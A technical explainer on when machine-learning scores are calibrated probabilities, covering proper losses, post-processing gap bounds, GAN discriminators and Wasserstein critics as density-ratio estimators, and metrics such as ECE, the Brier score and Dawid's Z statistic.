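The rescaled value is the expected score when a draw counts as half a point, as in chess. It equals the probability of winning only if draws are impossible. For example, a value of 0.2 rescales to 0.6, which could describe a quiet position with a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of a draw, or a sharp position with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing. In the quiet position, 0.6 is three times the chance of winning.

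Log loss would not solve this if the target for a draw were ½, because the best prediction would still be the average target. The network needs separate outputs for wins, draws and losses. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program based on the same approach, originally counted draws as half a win too. According to Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), every Lc0 network since July 2019 has instead predicted a probability for each of the three outcomes. Lc0 (2023) announced a rescaling step to make these probabilities more realistic.

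According to seminar slides from the University at Buffalo, chess programs can transform their evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Because the choice of move depends on that order, strong play is not evidence that the evaluations are calibrated.

### When the model cannot reach the optimum

All these optima assume that a network can choose the best output for each input separately. In practice, changing the network's weights to improve one output also changes others. Mey and Loog prove that, with a suitable strictly proper composite loss, the model with the lowest average loss gives the true probabilities if and only if the model can represent them. Otherwise, training finds the closest available approximation, with closeness defined by the loss.

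Calibration is a weaker requirement than getting every true probability right, but a restricted model can still fail to meet it. In the example from Błasiok and colleagues, where the two classes overlap only between x = −1 and x = 1, the logistic regression with the lowest log loss is approximately σ(1.45x). It gives 0.79 at x = 0.9, where only half of the cases are positive, and 0.83 at x = 1.1, where all of them are. More data would not help, since the model is already the best logistic fit to the whole population.

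However, the loss would fall if one replaced every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every higher output with 1 and every lower output with 0. This correction uses only the score, not the original input. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its scores lowers the average loss.

If a classifier gives the score 0.8 to a group in which 60% of cases are positive, replacing 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the average loss for that group, because the loss is strictly proper. If 80% are positive, any other score raises it. Calibration therefore means only that no remapping of the scores would lower the loss. A calibrated classifier, such as one that always predicts the base rate, can still have a much higher loss than the best possible classifier.

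### The post-processing gap

Real networks are rarely calibrated exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version. They allow only gentle corrections, which replace a score f with f + η(f), where η changes by no more than the score itself does. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in average squared loss that such a correction can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, smCE, a measure of miscalibration that is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier, and prove that

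smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2·smCE.

smCE is the largest average value of (y − f)·η(f), where y is again 1 or 0 and η is a gently varying function between −1 and 1. If this average is β for some η, adding β·η(f) to each score changes the average squared loss by −2β² plus β² times the average of η². Since η² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β², which proves the lower bound. For the upper bound, adding a correction η(f) to each score reduces the average loss by twice the average of (y − f)·η(f), minus the average of η². This reduction is at most 2·smCE because the average of η² is never negative.

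For example, if half of all cases are positive and a classifier always outputs 0.6, smCE is 0.1 and the best correction lowers the squared loss by 0.01. Because smCE is squared in the lower bound, a developer who finds that no gentle correction lowers the loss by more than 0.01 can conclude only that smCE is at most 0.1.

With log loss, the correction has to act on the logit. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs whose true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. As the predictions approach 0 and 1, smCE approaches only 0.05, but the log loss and the possible improvement grow without limit. When the corrections change the logit gently and by at most 4, the possible improvement is between 2·smCE² and 4·smCE, using a version of smCE defined on logits. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends these bounds to more than two classes.

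The theorem suggests why some large networks are calibrated without special effort. A few extra layers can compute a gentle correction of the score, so a deep network can often learn that correction during training, while logistic regression can't. If training has already made every such correction that would lower the loss, the post-processing gap is small. Błasiok and colleagues present this as a heuristic and have no proof that ordinary training makes the gap small. The gap also has to be small on new data, because a network that has memorised its training labels has no gap on the training set but can still give badly wrong scores on new inputs.

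### Guarantees for regularised training

Błasiok and colleagues prove a guarantee for idealised training that minimises squared loss plus λ times the model's complexity. Suppose the model can represent every gentle correction of its own output, and each correction adds at most 1 to the complexity. If some correction lowered the loss by more than λ, the corrected model would have a lower total, and training would have produced it instead. So no correction can lower the loss by more than λ, which means smCE is at most √λ. The proof assumes that training uses the whole population and finds the exact minimum.

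*L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) replaces the abstract complexity with a standard penalty, λ times the squared size of the fitted function, and the population with a finite training set. On the training data, smooth calibration error (smCE) is at most √(λ + err), where err is how far the loss plus penalty remains above its minimum after training. With λ = 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the bound is 0.1. On new data, the bound has extra terms that grow with the model's flexibility and shrink with the number of examples. A higher λ makes the model less flexible but loosens the bound on the training data, so an intermediate λ is best.

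Their experiments on synthetic one-dimensional data show this trade-off, with smCE highest at low and high λ and lowest in the middle. The exception was log loss with an extremely high λ, where the model predicted the base rate for every input and its calibration error fell to almost zero. The guarantee covers only calibration, so a model can satisfy it even if it doesn't distinguish between inputs.

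The result also requires that the model can represent gentle corrections of its own output, a condition that often fails. Fujisawa and Futami study kernel methods, which base each prediction on an input's similarity to the training examples. For the Laplace kernel, a common similarity function, the condition holds when each input is a single number, as in recalibration, but fails with two or more input features. It always fails for the popular Gaussian kernel.

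For those cases they prove a weaker bound. With λ fixed, halving the part of the bound that depends on the amount of data takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times under the stronger result. The weaker bound is not very informative at realistic dataset sizes. For a Gaussian kernel with a million training examples, 95% confidence and the most favourable λ, it is about 0.38, which is the error of a classifier that always outputs 0.88 when half of all cases are positive.

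Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove calibration guarantees for boosted decision trees and two-layer neural networks. For boosted trees, the calibration error on the training data falls roughly in proportion to the number of boosting rounds if each tree is at least as deep as the number of input features. With 20 features, a tree that deep can have over a million endpoints, and the bound for new data is informative only if examples far outnumber endpoints. They acknowledge that shallow trees, which the theorem does not cover, are often well calibrated in practice.

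The result for neural networks assumes that a related kernel method could separate the positive and negative training cases completely, with a margin. Under that assumption, enough data and training can make both the calibration error and the share of wrong decisions as small as desired. Wrong decisions can be that rare only if almost every input has a true probability close to 0 or 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover problems such as medical prognosis, where similar patients have different outcomes and a score of 0.7 would need to mean 70%.

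## What a discriminator's score is the probability of

A discriminator that minimises log loss estimates the probability that an input came from the real data rather than from the generative model. This probability applies to the mixture of real and generated samples used in training, which is normally half and half. It changes if the mixture or the generative model changes.

### The optimal discriminator

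Write p_data(x) for how likely an input x is under the real data, and p_model(x) for how likely it is under the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues find the best score D(x) for each input separately. With an equal mixture, training maximises

p_data(x)·ln D(x) + p_model(x)·ln(1 − D(x)),

which is log loss with the sign reversed. The slope with respect to D(x) is zero when p_data(x)/D(x) = p_model(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best score is

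D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)).

Dividing this by 1 − D(x) gives

D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p_data(x) / p_model(x).

The right-hand side is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the input is under the data than under the generator. For a sigmoid output, this ratio is e^z, so the logit z is the logarithm of the ratio.

Suppose 3% of real photos and 1% of generated ones show a dog on a beach, and the discriminator can detect nothing else about them. The density ratio for these photos is 3, so the discriminator's best score is 0.75.

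The formula contains only the two frequencies, so the score doesn't measure quality. If 5% of real photos carry a watermark but only 1% of generated ones do, a watermark is evidence that a photo is real, and a watermarked photo scores 0.83. If the generator produces flawless cat pictures nine times as often as they appear in the real data, a flawless cat picture scores 0.1. A discriminator that separates human answers from a language model's answers would likewise estimate the probability that a human wrote the answer, not that the answer is true, since humans also write false answers.

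The training loss also does not determine what D(x) should be for inputs that neither source ever produces, though the network still outputs a number for them.

### Changing the mixture

If the mixture is not half and half, Bayes' rule gives

odds that x is real = density ratio × (share of real inputs / share of generated inputs).

A score of 0.9 from balanced training means a density ratio of 9. If only 1% of the inputs are real, the odds that an input with this score is real are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so the probability is about 0.08.

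| Score under a 1:1 mixture | Density ratio | Probability if 10% are real | Probability if 1% are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The same correction works for any classifier. Alsulaimawi (2026) explains in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* that the density ratio depends only on how inputs are distributed within each class, so a new base rate requires no retraining. For an output o between −1 and 1 whose optimum is 2p − 1, the density ratio is (1 + o)/(1 − o) times the ratio of negatives to positives in training. An output of 0.8 from a network trained on 20% positives gives a density ratio of 9 × 4 = 36.

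Alsulaimawi's example is a diagnostic system trained on patients from a specialist hospital, where the disease is common, and then used in primary care, where it is rare. The correction works only if sick patients look the same in both places. If the disease is usually milder in primary care, the density ratio is different there, so adjusting the odds is not enough.

Class weighting has the same effect as changing the mixture. If a strictly proper loss counts every positive case w times, the best prediction for an input with true probability p is

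q = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

which has w times the true odds. Dividing the odds by w undoes the weighting. For a sigmoid output this means subtracting ln w from the raw score. If 1% of cases are positive and the developer gives them a weight of 99, the network learns the scores of a balanced training set, and the correction is to subtract 4.6. For a network trained with log loss on (1 + tanh(z))/2, the log-odds are 2z, so the amount to subtract from z is only 2.3.

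Multiplying every score by the same number until the average matches the base rate gives wrong probabilities for individual inputs. Going from an average of 50% to 1% would mean multiplying by 0.02. No input could then get a probability above 0.02, but the table shows that an input with a balanced score of 0.999 should get 0.91.

*E-valuator* (2025) applies the odds correction to AI agents. A verifier scores each step an agent takes, and the method compares how likely the scores so far are under each of two outcomes. It trains a logistic regression to predict the outcome from the scores, then divides the resulting odds by the outcome odds in the calibration data. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough to keep the false alarm rate at the chosen level, and the method detected more than the alternatives.

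### Is a score with the wrong base rate a probability?

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN* (2025), which studies a network that helps reconstruct particle tracks in a detector, warns that "in general the output of a binary classifier is not a probability". Others reply that the score of a classifier trained on a balanced set is a probability with the wrong base rate. On this view the score is inaccurate, like an estimate from a biased sample, but the rules of probability still apply to it.

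The disagreement is partly about wording, but the two descriptions suggest different repairs. If only the base rate is wrong, multiplying the odds by one known number corrects every score. If the network also fits its own training mixture badly, no single number corrects every score, and the repair requires labelled data. *ACORN* takes the second approach. It computes the share of true connections at each score, fits a smooth curve to those shares and replaces each score with the curve's value.

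A developer can find out which case applies by correcting the odds for the base rate and then comparing the resulting probabilities with observed frequencies. If the network fits well, "wrong base rate" is the more accurate description, because the score is an exact probability for a population with a different base rate from the user's. Training on balanced data is not evidence that a network fits well.

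### A moving target

While a generator is training, the mixture stays half real and half generated, but the generated half keeps changing. A score of 0.7 means that an input is 7/3 times as likely under the data as under the generator at that moment. Suppose 2% of real photos show a bicycle. While the generator draws bicycles 0.5% of the time, the best score for a bicycle is 0.8. The best score falls to 0.5 when the generator reaches 2%, and to 0.25 if the generator's rate rises to 6%. The same photo gets a different score at each of these stages, so scores from different stages of training are not comparable, and a recalibration for one version of the generator may be wrong for the next.

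The discriminator also has to be close to optimal for the current generator. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between updating the two networks, with one discriminator update per generator update in their experiments, because training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation. They expect it to stay near the optimum only if the generator changes slowly enough.

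If the generator matches the data, p_data and p_model are equal and the best score is 0.5 for every input. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* that if the discriminator still gave some samples higher scores, the generator would learn to produce more of them, and its output would drift away from the data again. So when the match is stable, the scores can't show which inputs are common in the data and which are rare. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when this training is used to imitate an expert, the discriminator ends up unusable as a reward function.

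When half the samples are real and half are generated, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated because it equals the base rate. But a discriminator that has learned nothing can output 0.5 everywhere, so that score alone doesn't show that the generator is good.

Dai and colleagues keep the discriminator from settling at 0.5 everywhere by adding a term to the generator's objective that favours varied output and balances the discriminator's influence. The discriminator then assigns each input an energy, which at the optimum equals −ln p_data(x) plus an unknown constant. An input with an energy 2 lower than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as common in the data. This energy is more informative than a constant 0.5, but it is not the probability that the input is real.

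### Least-squares discriminators

*Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2016) replaces log loss with squared loss to help train the generator. With log loss, a generated sample that the discriminator already classifies as real produces almost no gradient, even if it is far from any real sample. Squared loss still produces a gradient that moves such a sample toward the real ones.

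With target b for real samples and a for generated ones, the best output is

(b·p_data(x) + a·p_model(x)) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x)).

With targets 1 and 0, the optimal output is again p, the probability that the input is real under an equal mixture of real and generated data. With targets 1 and −1, it is 2p − 1, which is 0 when the generator matches the data. Peng and colleagues used the second set of targets to train their discriminator for animated characters, so an output of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 0.7 and a density ratio of 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, provided that the network is near its optimum. Mao and colleagues found that the two sets of targets performed similarly, so the choice matters mainly for interpreting the scores.

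### Wasserstein critics

A Wasserstein critic is trained to make its average output on real samples exceed its average output on generated samples by as much as possible. Its outputs for any two inputs may differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, since otherwise the gap between the averages could grow without limit. The largest possible gap under this restriction is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

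Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, call the network a "critic" because it is "not trained to classify". They approximately enforce the restriction on the critic's slope with the penalty λ(‖∇f‖ − 1)², where ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the output at a given input and λ is 10. They apply the penalty at random points on straight lines between real and generated samples.

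A critic's output has no natural zero, since adding a constant to every output leaves the gap between the real and generated averages unchanged. Its scale depends on the units of the input, so measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the best critic's outputs 255 times as large. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, note that the outputs can no longer be read as real or fake. In one of their examples, real inputs follow a bell curve around 0, and generated inputs follow an equal mix of two such curves, around −1 and 1. An optimal critic outputs −|x| for an input x. The table compares this output with the true probability that x is real, calculated from the formulas for the bell curves.

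| x | Probability of being real (1:1 mixture) | Critic −|x| | Sigmoid of the critic | Sigmoid of the critic plus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

Both critics are optimal, and neither sigmoid column is close to the true probabilities.

The critic ranks the inputs correctly in this example, but it won't always do so. Suppose real inputs are 1 or 10 with equal chance, while generated inputs are 0 in 60% of cases and 7 in the other 40%. Turning the generated distribution into the real one only requires moving probability to the right, so the best critic is f(x) = x, plus any constant. It gives 7 to an input that is always generated and 1 to an input that is always real. The correct probabilities that these inputs are real are 0 and 1 respectively, and no increasing function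 of the critic's output can produce them.

### A critic bounded by tanh

Tang, Hiraoka and colleagues (2023), in *HumanMimic*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk and run like a person, using a Wasserstein critic to compare its movements with human ones. Early in training the critic's output for the robot's movements quickly fell to large negative values. The reward for natural movement, e^D, was then almost zero, and the robot failed to learn. Tang and colleagues therefore put a tanh into the critic's loss, which became

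−E_data[tanh(ηD)] + E_model[tanh(ηD)] + λ·E[max(0, ‖∇D‖ − 1)²].

E_data averages over human movements, E_model averages over robot movements, D is the critic's raw score, and η is a constant that they recommend setting between 0.1 and 0.5. The last term penalises only slopes above 1, as Petzka and colleagues had proposed.

The bounded value t = tanh(ηD) lies between −1 and 1, like the output of a least-squares discriminator, but it has a different meaning. Without the penalty, an input x contributes

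(p_model(x) − p_data(x))·t

to the loss. As with any linear loss on a tanh output, the best t is 1 wherever the human data are likelier and −1 wherever the robot's movements are.

Values in between therefore reflect the penalty, apart from any effect of incomplete training. For t to rise from −0.9 to 0.9, D must increase by 2.94/η. If the slope of D is at most 1, the two inputs must be at least 5.9 units apart when η is 0.5, and at least 29 units apart when η is 0.1. A movement can have t = 0.4 because it is close to a region where the other source is more likely, and changing η or λ would change that value even with the same data.

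The similarity to a probability is closer when η is 0.5, because the reward e^D then equals (1 + t)/(1 − t), which is the density ratio for a least-squares discriminator with targets 1 and −1. It isn't the density ratio for this critic, because the loss is linear in t. The tanh also doesn't bound the reward, which uses the raw score D.

| Discriminator or critic | Best output when the data are 3 times as likely as the model | How to get the probability under a 1:1 mixture |
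|---|---|---|
| Log loss, sigmoid output | 0.75 | read directly |
| Least squares, targets 0 and 1 | 0.75 | read directly |
| Least squares, targets −1 and 1 | 0.5 | (1 + output)/2 |
| Wasserstein critic | depends on distances between inputs | not possible from the output alone |
| Tanh-bounded critic, no penalty | 1 | not possible; shows only the likelier source |
| Tanh-bounded critic with penalty | depends on distances, η and λ | not possible from the output alone |

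### A direct test of the density ratio

Ordinary GAN training can succeed with badly calibrated scores. Turner, Hung and colleagues (2019), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a method that depends on their numerical values. After training, it uses the discriminator to choose among the generator's images. It holds one image x, draws a new candidate x′ from the generator, and switches to the candidate with probability

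min(1, r(x′)/r(x)), where r = D/(1 − D).

The output is the image held after many steps. If the discriminator is perfect and the generator can produce every kind of real image, the images selected this way follow the distribution of the real data, even if the generator's own images don't. Turner and colleagues start each chain from a real image and run it for 640 steps in most experiments. If the chain accepts no candidate, they restart it from a generated image.

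The method needs accurate scores, not just a correct ranking. If the held image has a true score of 0.8 and the candidate 0.5, the density ratios are 4 and 1, and the method should switch to the candidate 25% of the time. A discriminator that gives the held image 0.99 instead of 0.8 ranks the two images the same way, but the method would then switch only 1% of the time.

To check calibration, Turner and colleagues used a statistic proposed by the statistician Philip Dawid. For N held-out images with labels y (1 for real, 0 for generated), it is

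Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √(Σ D(x)(1 − D(x))).

The numerator is the number of real images minus the number that the scores predict. The denominator is the typical size of this difference when the scores are calibrated, in which case Z should usually lie between −2 and 2. They tested a DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. Over the first 60 passes through the training data, Z for the raw discriminator ranged from −77.57 to 48.98. The scores were therefore far too high on average at some points and far too low at others, as one might expect when the generator keeps changing.

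They then fitted a correction from score to probability on held-out images, half of them real and half generated, because the formula for r assumes an equal mixture. The correction narrowed the range of Z to between −2.91 and 3.60. If a calibrated classifier is checked 60 times, there is a 95% probability that all the values stay within 3.35 of zero, so the corrected scores came close to passing.

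Z has two weaknesses as a measure of calibration. First, it grows with the number of images, so −77.57 is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration but doesn't show how large the miscalibration is. If scores were near 0.5, that value would mean an average error of 39 percentage points on 10,000 images, but only 4 points on a million. Second, Z misses errors that cancel. If half the images score 0.9 and 70% of them are real, while the other half score 0.1 and 30% of them are real, Z is about zero. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 also passes. Turner and colleagues observed something similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where unstable training produced "trivially calibrated" discriminators for a while.

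As separate evidence, Turner and colleagues measured the quality of the selected images with the Inception score. This score is higher when another image classifier assigns each image clearly to one class and the images together cover many classes.

| Generator and data | No selection | Selection with raw scores | Selection with recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 2.88 | 3.11 | 3.38 |
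| DCGAN, CelebA | 2.33 | 2.68 | 3.11 |
| Wasserstein GAN, CIFAR-10 | 3.07 | not applicable | 3.31 |
| Wasserstein GAN, CelebA | 2.79 | not applicable | 2.89 |

More than half of the improvement for the DCGAN came from recalibration. The raw scores therefore contained useful information about the density ratio, but their values were distorted. But the Inception score doesn't compare the images with the real data, so a higher score doesn't prove that the ratios were right. Selection by raw score wasn't possible for the Wasserstein GANs because a critic's output isn't a probability.

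Recalibration does not guarantee a correct density ratio. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that recalibration is possible even when the learned ratio is a poor approximation of the true one. Errors on individual images can remain after recalibration and cancel out among images with the same score.

### Super-resolution discriminators

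In *DifAugGAN*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of discriminators for super-resolution, which turns a small image into a sharp larger one. They defined the discriminator's confidence as the larger of D and 1 − D, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of images with similar confidence. Across two training methods and two test sets, the discriminators had an accuracy of 95.2% to 97.5% and an ECE of 6.9% to 9.6%.

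These figures imply that the discriminators were often underconfident. One was 97.0% accurate with an ECE of 8.8%. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 3.0 points of the ECE, and underconfidence must account for at least 5.8. A score of 0.8 from this discriminator would probably have understated the chance that the image was real.

Niu and colleagues then trained the discriminators on images with added random noise, and the ECE fell to between 2.8% and 7.4%. In one case it dropped from 6.9% to 2.8% while accuracy stayed at 97.5%. They argue that better calibration gives the generator better feedback. The enlarged images became closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but they often scored slightly worse on measures of perceived similarity. The noise also changes what the discriminator learns in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

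### Density ratios against a fixed reference

Classifiers estimate density ratios more reliably when neither source changes during training. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, tested this on an artificial particle physics problem with five measurements per event and known exact densities. They trained and then froze a reference model that can generate events and compute their density. They then trained classifiers to tell signal events from reference events, and background events from reference events, with five million examples per class. They averaged the estimates from four networks to get each final ratio.

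A correct density ratio averages exactly 1 over the reference events, and the two learned ratios averaged 0.9992 and 0.9998. Multiplying them by the reference density gave estimates of the signal and background densities, whose logarithms had correlations of 0.981 and 0.985 with the exact values. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara then estimated the strength of the signal in a test sample. They got 1.24 from the learned densities and 1.19 from the exact ones, a small difference compared with the statistical uncertainty of 0.56. Modelling the two densities separately, without classifiers, gave a signal strength of about 3.

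The average is a weak check by itself, because a ratio that is too high for some events and too low for others can still average 1. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara point out that rescaling the ratios to average 1 doesn't fix these local errors. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) puts error bars on a learned ratio by modeling its logarithm as a weighted sum of several networks' outputs and estimating the uncertainty in the weights. The error bars rely on the assumption that some choice of weights gives the true ratio.

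Relative errors in the density ratio are likely to be largest for extreme scores. Raising D from 0.990 to 0.999 is a change of less than one percentage point, but it raises the ratio from 99 to 999. A discriminator can therefore have a small ECE and still give a ratio that is off by a factor of ten.

*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) found errors of this size in networks that evaluate glass evidence. The paper compared calibration across 21 training runs of its best model. In the best run, calibration was generally good, but the most extreme likelihood ratios were too strong by roughly a factor of ten. In the median run, a few false positives left the strong positive ratios badly miscalibrated.

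Extreme ratios can also fail for numerical reasons. *Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) estimated the density of a classifier's scores in each of two groups and divided one by the other. For some extreme scores, a density was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so the logarithm of the ratio was not finite. Working with logarithms from the start avoids this problem.

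The forensic error matters most when the base rate is low. If the odds that a suspect was at the scene are 1 to 1,000 before the glass evidence, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the correct ratio is 1,000, the probability is 50%.

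## How calibration is measured

A calibration test compares predicted probabilities with the outcomes of labelled cases. The tester first converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula under test, such as σ(z) or (1 + tanh(z))/2. The result applies to the network and the formula together, so a network can pass with one formula and fail with another. The labelled cases should come from the population in which people will use the score, and the network must not have trained on them.

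The tester then sorts the cases into bins by their predictions and computes the mean prediction and the share of positives in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the share of positives against the mean prediction. The points lie near the diagonal if the predictions are calibrated, and below it where the predictions are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here is an example with 1,000 cases:

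| Cases | Mean prediction | Share positive | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040 |

The ECE is 0.095, so the predictions are off by 9.5 percentage points on average. Unlike the ECE, the diagram shows the direction of the errors. Predictions around 0.2 are too low and the others are too high.

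### Confidence in the predicted class

Many evaluations instead compare top-label confidence, the probability that the model gives to the class it scores highest, with the share of correct decisions. With two classes, this confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of a positive. Niu and colleagues measured the calibration of their super-resolution discriminators this way.

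Top-label confidence can be calibrated even when p is not. Suppose 100 cases get p = 0.2 and 30 of them are positive, while another 100 get p = 0.8 and 90 of them are positive. The confidence is 0.8 in all 200 cases, and the decision is right in 70 + 90 = 160 of them, or 80%. But p is 10 percentage points too low in both groups. With two classes, calibrated values of p always give calibrated confidence.

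With more than two classes, top-label confidence ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators often use top-label confidence anyway because binning the full set of class probabilities would take too many bins.

### Problems with binned ECE

The exact ECE is the average of |E[y | f(x)] − f(x)|, so estimating it directly requires a separate outcome frequency for every distinct score. But a neural network rarely gives two inputs exactly the same score, so most scores in a sample occur only once, and the observed frequency at each of those scores is 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore group nearby scores into bins and compute a frequency for each bin.

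*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows that small changes can greatly alter both exact and binned ECE. Its example has two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.49 for the negative input and 0.51 for the positive one, its exact ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49, although it has become slightly more informative. The binned ECE of these new outputs depends on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two inputs and the ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both inputs fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. The paper also cites two studies of real models in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

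Wide bins hide errors in the same way. If all the cases in the 1,000-case example were put in a single bin, the mean prediction would be 0.46 and the share of positives 0.415, so the ECE would be only 0.045.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because chance alone creates gaps. If 100 calibrated cases all get a prediction of 0.5, the number of positives has a standard deviation of 5, so the observed frequency has a standard deviation of 0.05. The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, or 0.04. ECE counts gaps in either direction as errors, so they don't average out across bins. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sampling error of order √(m/T) for m bins and T cases, so using ten times as many bins makes the error about three times as large.

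A tester can estimate this bias by drawing an artificial label for each case, making it positive with the case's predicted probability, and computing the ECE on those labels. The predictions are calibrated for the artificial labels by construction. In the 1,000-case example, this would give an ECE of about 0.017 on average, so chance does not plausibly explain an ECE of 0.095.

### The Brier score

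The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and label, needs no bins. But it measures more than calibration. If q is the share of positives among cases with prediction p, then

average of (p − y)² = average of (p − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

Let p be the predicted probability and q the fraction of cases with that prediction that are positive. The average of (p − q)² is the squared calibration error. The average of q(1 − q) is the refinement term, which measures the remaining uncertainty and is low when the predictions separate likely positives from unlikely ones. Berta and colleagues note that every proper loss splits into calibration error and remaining uncertainty in this way.

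If every prediction in the 1,000-case example equals its bin's mean, the Brier score is 0.223, of which 0.012 is calibration error and 0.211 is refinement. Always predicting the base rate of 0.415 would remove the calibration error but raise refinement to 0.243, so the miscalibrated classifier has the better Brier score.

A Brier score near zero guarantees a small calibration error, because neither of its two terms can be negative. A higher score can come from either term. For example, predicting 0.5 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. Separating the two terms requires an estimate of q, which brings back the problem of choosing bins.

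### Errors that cancel

Dawid's Z statistic, which Turner and colleagues used on their discriminators, also avoids bins because it compares only the totals of actual and predicted positives. In the 1,000-case example, these totals are 415 and 460. If the predictions were calibrated, the typical difference would be √(500 × 0.16 + 300 × 0.24 + 200 × 0.09), or about 13, so Z = −45/13 = −3.5, well outside the usual range of −2 to 2.

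Now suppose that 34% of the cases with a prediction of 0.2 are positive, instead of 25%. The calibration is worse, and the ECE rises to 0.14. But this bin now has 70 more positives than predicted, and the other two have 30 + 40 = 70 fewer. The total matches the prediction exactly, so Z = 0. Z sums the signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and it can detect only an overall tendency to predict too high or too low.

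Weights can fix this. Multiply each difference y − p by a weight w that depends only on the prediction, and use

Z = Σ w(y − p) / √(Σ w²p(1 − p)).

With a weight of −1 for predictions below 0.5 and 1 for those above, the weighted errors add up to −140 instead of 0, and Z is −10.7. The tester has to choose the weights without looking at the labels, because otherwise the tester could fit them to chance errors.

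A plot can also reveal cancelling errors. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends plotting cumulative differences rather than binned reliability diagrams. The tester sorts the cases by prediction and plots the running total of y − p, divided by the number of cases. When 34% of the 0.2 group is positive, the curve climbs to 0.07 over the first 500 cases, then falls to 0.04 and finally to 0. Z reflects only the end of this curve. The tester also doesn't have to choose between wide bins, which hide errors, and narrow bins, which are noisy.

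### Distance to calibration

Błasiok and colleagues define the distance to calibration as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = minimum of E|f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated g.

For the classifier that outputs 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is at most 0.01, since changing both outputs to 0.5 would calibrate it. Unlike ECE, this measure doesn't jump when the predictions change slightly.

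However, the distance depends on the inputs, and most calibration tests use only predictions and labels. The following example, based on a proof by Błasiok and colleagues, has two populations that such a test can't distinguish.

| Group of inputs | Share of cases | Prediction | Share positive in population A | Share positive in population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
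| 3 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

In both populations, 60% of cases with a prediction of 0.4 are positive, as are 40% of cases with a prediction of 0.6. In A, swapping the predictions of groups 1 and 4 gives perfect calibration. This changes a fifth of the predictions by 0.2, so the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier is at most 0.04. In B, the nearest calibrated classifier outputs 0.5 for everyone, and the distance is 0.1.

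Predictions and labels therefore determine only a range for the distance. Call the ends of this range the lower and upper distance.

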